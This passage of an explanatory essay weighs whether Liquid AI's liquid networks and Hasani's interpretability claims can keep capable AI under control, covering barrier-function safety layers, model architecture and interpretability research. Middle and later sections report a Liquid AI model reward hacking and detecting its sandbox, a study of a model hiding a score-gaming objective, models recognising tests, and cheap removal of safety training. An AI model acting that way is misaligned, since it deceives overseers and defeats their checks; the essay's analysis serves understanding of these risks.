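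A driver controls acceleration, though, and cannot change speed instantly. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a higher-order version of the condition, which applies it again to the margin by which the car satisfies it the first time. With α at 0.5 both times, the closing speed v may change by at most 0.25b − v per second. A car that is 30 metres behind and closing at 10 metres per second has a limit of −5, so it must brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder. It can do that on a dry road, but on ice, where the tyres might manage only 1 or 2, no available command meets the condition, and a guarantee worked out for dry asphalt no longer holds.

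In BarrierNet, a neural network outputs a command and the last layer solves a small optimisation problem to find the best permitted one. Older barrier methods often kept machines further from obstacles than necessary. BarrierNet lets training adjust the rate constant α to the situation, as long as it stays positive. If α doubled to 1 in the simple version of the example, the car could approach at 20 metres per second from 30 metres away, but its approach speed limit at 10 metres would still be zero, even if the network were badly trained. The team tested the layer on merging traffic and on robots avoiding obstacles in two and three dimensions.

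The guarantee holds only if the model of how the machine moves is correct and someone has specified, by hand or from data, what counts as unsafe. The layer also depends on accurate obstacle positions. If a camera system measures a gap of 30 metres when the true gap is 20, the layer may let the car approach at 10 metres per second when the limit should be 5. The layer does not protect cyclists if nobody has written a barrier function for them.

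Xiao and colleagues present BarrierNet as a layer for any neural controller, and the proof does not depend on liquid neurons. An engineer could therefore attach it to a transformer, the kind of model Hasani calls a black box in interviews, and get the same 10-metre guarantee under the same conditions.

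## Would this approach keep a highly capable AI under control?

Hasani promised in his TED talk that engineers could make liquid networks larger without losing control of them. To keep that promise, models with billions of parameters would have to use the same mathematics that engineers understand in a 19-neuron network, but the general-purpose models his company sells omit most of it. Understanding the mathematics would also have to be enough to keep a very capable system safe.

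### What happened to the equations

In mid-2026 Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution why liquid networks are hard to enlarge. AI chips are fast because they do many calculations at once. If each step of a network only multiplies the state by one number and adds another, a chip can merge steps in advance. If x₁ = ax₀ + b and x₂ = cx₁ + d, then x₂ = (ca)x₀ + (cb + d), and the chip can calculate both brackets before x₀ is available. Separate processors can therefore work on different parts of a long text at the same time. If each step also passes its result through a sigmoid, the steps generally can't be merged this way, and the second has to wait for the first. Liquid neurons nest several such nonlinear functions inside one another.

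He went on to say that "scaling laws define architecture", meaning that the larger a network is, the less structure it should have. Structure here is whatever designers build into the way the parts interact, such as gates and feedback. He thinks structure helps small, specialised models, but that plain matrix multiplication does better at trillions of parameters. He said that anyone who wants the most powerful AI needs the algorithm with the fewest built-in assumptions.

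This is hard to reconcile with his argument about control. Designers understand the structure they build in before training starts. If more capable systems need less of it, designers will know least in advance about the most capable systems. Hasani did not discuss this. He said that the main use of architecture research had been efficiency, but his host, Nathan Labenz, never asked him about safety, so the remark is not a retraction of what he said in 2024 and 2025.

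Liquid AI also uses an automated search to do much of its design work. Hasani complained in the interview that the big laboratories instead rely on a few star researchers, "the Avengers of the architectures", who adjust models by intuition. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the search for its second generation of models compared many kinds of building block, including closed-form liquid networks. The search scored candidates on more than 50 tests of quality, and on speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and a laptop with an AMD chip. It repeatedly chose short convolutions with a few attention layers, and the final design contained no liquid networks. Ease of analysis was not one of the criteria, so this result is not evidence that liquid networks are less interpretable.

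LFM3, which Liquid AI released in October 2026, has a similar design. Its first model has 24 layers, of which 13 are convolutions, five are sliding-window attention and six are global attention. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A convolution blends each token with its close neighbours, using the same learned weights throughout the text. LFM3's convolutions span seven tokens. An attention layer calculates how relevant other tokens are to the current one and mixes in their information accordingly. Sliding-window attention covers only the nearest 256 tokens, while global attention covers the whole text so far.

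The older LFM2 convolution shows what remains of the liquid idea. For each token, the layer starts with a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by learned weights to get three new lists, B, C and v. It then computes

y = B × v

z = a weighted sum of y over the last three tokens

output = C × z

and applies one more set of weights. B and C are gates. They determine how much of each token enters the sum and how much of the result leaves it, and they change with the input, as f does in a liquid neuron. But the layer has no time constant, no leak and no target level A, so the boundedness theorem does not apply to it. Doubling h doubles B, C and v, which makes the output eight times as large. To stop such growth from running away, LFM2 rescales the numbers before each layer, a standard technique in transformers.

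The convolutions also make up a small share of the model. The dimensions in the report imply that the 1.2-billion-parameter version of LFM2 has about 170 million parameters in its convolution layers, 60 million in attention and 800 million in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, as they do in most transformers. Tracing one of LFM2's mistakes to its cause would be much like doing so in a transformer of that size.

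In fairness to Hasani, he described his models as white boxes in early 2025, before LFM2 came out. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that people still use the original liquid networks for sensor data, physical simulations and tasks that need an answer within microseconds. His argument about known equations can still apply in those uses.

### Repairing faults from the outside

Hasani had said that engineers could trace a white-box model's error to its source and correct it. In July 2026 his company, Liquid AI, published *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, which describes how it corrected a fault in which a model repeats the same passage until it reaches its length limit. Small models that reason in writing before they answer are especially prone to this fault.

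The company blames the repetition on three things that work together. When a model is stuck, it falls back on words that training has made too likely, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Each repetition then makes the next one more probable, until the probability is close to 1. Developers also usually run these models on settings that favour the most probable word, so the model can't stop repeating itself.

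To fix this, the engineers collected answers in which a passage of at least 60 characters repeated at least four times, and found the token where the first repeat began. They then trained the model to prefer up to 20 sensible alternatives at that point while changing as little as possible elsewhere. In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the share of answers with loops on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 10.2 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

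That is a large improvement, but the remaining failures would still matter in long tasks. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, might have to answer 20 prompts this hard in one task. If each answer had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of looping, the agent would get stuck at least once in about a quarter of such tasks, compared with almost nine out of ten before the repair.

To Hasani's credit, the engineers located the fault precisely. But they found it in the model's text and its next-token probabilities, which every language model provides. They then repaired it with further training. None of this depended on the mathematics of liquid networks, so a company that sells transformers could do the same.

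Little else has been published on the safety of these models' internals. The *LFM2 Technical Report* has no interpretability results, and its one safety test covers the audio model, which refused 98.85 per cent of harmful spoken requests. A comparable model built on Meta's Llama, a transformer, refused 97.88 per cent, so a high score does not require a liquid design. The test does not show whether a determined user could get round the refusals. For the text models, the team removed examples of refusals from the training data, presumably so that the models would not turn down ordinary requests.

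### A clear controller with the wrong goal

Like alignment researchers, Hasani thinks that AI may surpass human abilities and that people have to keep it under control. He thinks the danger comes from opacity. Alignment researchers worry about opacity too, but also about badly specified goals, models that deceive their developers, misuse, and companies that fail to check their models properly.

An operator might tell a driverless minibus to reach the last stop on time. Each stop takes one minute, and the controller follows a rule that anyone can read: for every minute the bus is behind schedule, skip one stop. If the bus is eight minutes late, it drives past eight stops full of people and arrives on time. Engineers could have predicted this exactly and even proved that the bus would arrive on schedule, but the operator forgot to account for the passengers left behind.

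A defender of Hasani would answer that someone could have noticed the mistake in such a clear rule before the first journey. This is a real advantage of legible systems, but it shrinks as they get better at planning. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could read every line of its code, but they could not predict its moves without running it. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. Deep Blue was harmless because it could only move chess pieces and because "win the game" was the right goal. If a machine plans better than people do in the wider world, they may discover a mistake in its goal only from what it does.

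Liquid AI has met a modest version of this problem. *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), which announces a 24-billion-parameter model for agents, reports that the model sometimes hacked its rewards during training, scoring well without doing the work its developers wanted. It searched for the finished answer in a project's version history or on sites such as GitHub. It also detected that it was in a sandbox, a closed environment for training and testing.

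The company said that this behaviour looked emergent but that similar patterns in the training data might explain it. It responded by tightening the sandbox. This is a sensible precaution because it limits what the model can reach, but the model might still exploit another gap if it found one. This kind of reward hacking is common in the industry, and the case suggests that Liquid AI's models have the same problem as others, but not that they are worse.

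A model that can recognise a sandbox could also, in principle, deceive researchers by behaving well only when it detects a test. Liquid AI did not report that its model did this. Hasani's emphasis on the inside of the model is most useful here, because good behaviour in a test cannot show whether a model would behave the same way unobserved. If researchers could read the model's reasons directly, they would not have to rely on the test.

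Understanding a model does much less to prevent misuse. Liquid AI publishes the parameters of its models, and anyone can retrain LFM3 on a single graphics chip. This helps customers with specialised needs, as the company says, but a scammer can use the same tools to steer the model. Doing so may take little effort. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

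### Designing for understanding or studying the result

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a view close to Hasani's, tracing many of AI's risks to the fact that nobody understands how the models work inside. But Hasani would start with a design that engineers can analyse, while Amodei wants researchers to develop something like a brain scan for trained models before those models become too powerful.

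Anthropic now trains its Claude models to translate their internal numbers into readable text, and uses such methods to look for unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. Its researchers have also described a kind of workspace inside Claude that holds thoughts missing from its answers. If so, reading a model's answers is not enough, and Hasani is right that people need to look inside the model.

There is some evidence that this can work on a black box. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score its answers, and to hide this. They then asked four teams, who did not know about this objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not. However, the researchers had planted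 the fault, and the successful teams also searched the training data, so their success was not due to interpretability tools alone.

Some specialists have become less ambitious. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now prefers methods that researchers can test on a concrete task. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested. The most effective method there was activation steering, a simple technique in which researchers add a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs.

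Hasani has said that studying a large model neuron by neuron is ad hoc and very complicated, and he gets some support from a leading team's decision to give up on doing it in full. But activation steering is a limited counterexample to his view that control requires full understanding, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour in a useful way while much of the model remained unexplained.

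Such changes may not carry over to new situations, because a model may behave well in situations like those in its training and badly elsewhere. Liquid AI trains its models much as other companies do, with examples of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards. If this training does not generalise, there is no obvious reason why replacing some attention layers with convolutions would help, and Liquid AI did not test this in its LFM2 report. Hasani's promise that engineers can redirect a model partway through training would need evidence that the new behaviour holds in situations the model was not trained on.

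### Understood, or merely limited?

An AI system might be safe because people understand it well enough to correct it, or because it cannot do much harm, whether or not anyone understands it. Its safety record would look equally good in both cases.

A network of 19 neurons that steers a car cannot deceive anybody or copy itself to another computer, whether or not anyone understands its neurons. LFM3-1.7B can do much more, but without tools it scored only 7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Models like this may well pose no risk of the catastrophes Hasani described in his TED talk, but for now that is more because their abilities are limited than because anyone has analysed their internals.

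Those limits are changing quickly. LFM3-1.7B scored 41 on AutomationBench, a test of work in business software, while the company's earlier LFM2.5-2.6B scored less than 1. On WebArena-Verified, which tests tasks in a web browser, the score rose from 3 to 38. LFM3-1.7B has 35 per cent fewer parameters than the earlier model, so a small model is not necessarily weak. A safety case that relies on a model being weak therefore has to be checked again with every release.

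Hasani has a better case for narrow, local systems. Liquid AI has a contract with Mercedes-Benz for a voice model of about 600 megabytes that runs inside the car. Suppose such a model can issue only 40 commands, such as opening a window or changing the temperature. Engineers can test every command, block the windows from opening at high speed, and keep the model away from the brakes. The model also works offline and can keep the driver's conversations in the car. Dividing work among many small systems with few permissions is sound engineering, and the world would probably be safer if more companies did it. But the protection comes from the limited permissions, which would work equally well if the model were a small transformer.

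Running models locally also makes oversight harder. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can watch for misuse and switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the company can do neither. But any researcher can examine a published model, which outsiders cannot do with Claude.

Liquid AI is also planning local systems that are broader than a voice assistant in a car. According to Anthony (2026), in *Liquid AI builds personal AI around device-level context*, the company's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Li, described software that uses signals from phones, watches and cars to build an understanding of who the user is. Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that the model on a device could be "self-improving", with further training on the user's data. This training would remove the safety advantage of keeping the model's parameters fixed after testing.

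In the same interview, Hasani proposed using small models alongside the most sophisticated systems in the cloud, which would take the most difficult problems. A small model on a laptop would act as a router, handling simple requests itself and passing on the others after removing personal details. This protects privacy and saves energy, but the laptop's capabilities would then depend on the strongest model it can call, which will usually be one of the black boxes Hasani warned about.

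Hasani also supports building more capable AI. Current models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, an ability that emerged from training them to predict the next token. He thinks human intelligence draws on many more such abilities, including running simulations in one's head, and that researchers should look for forms of training that would make these emerge in machines. But designers do not build in emergent abilities, so they would have to discover after training what the system can do and how, as Anthropic's researchers now do with Claude.
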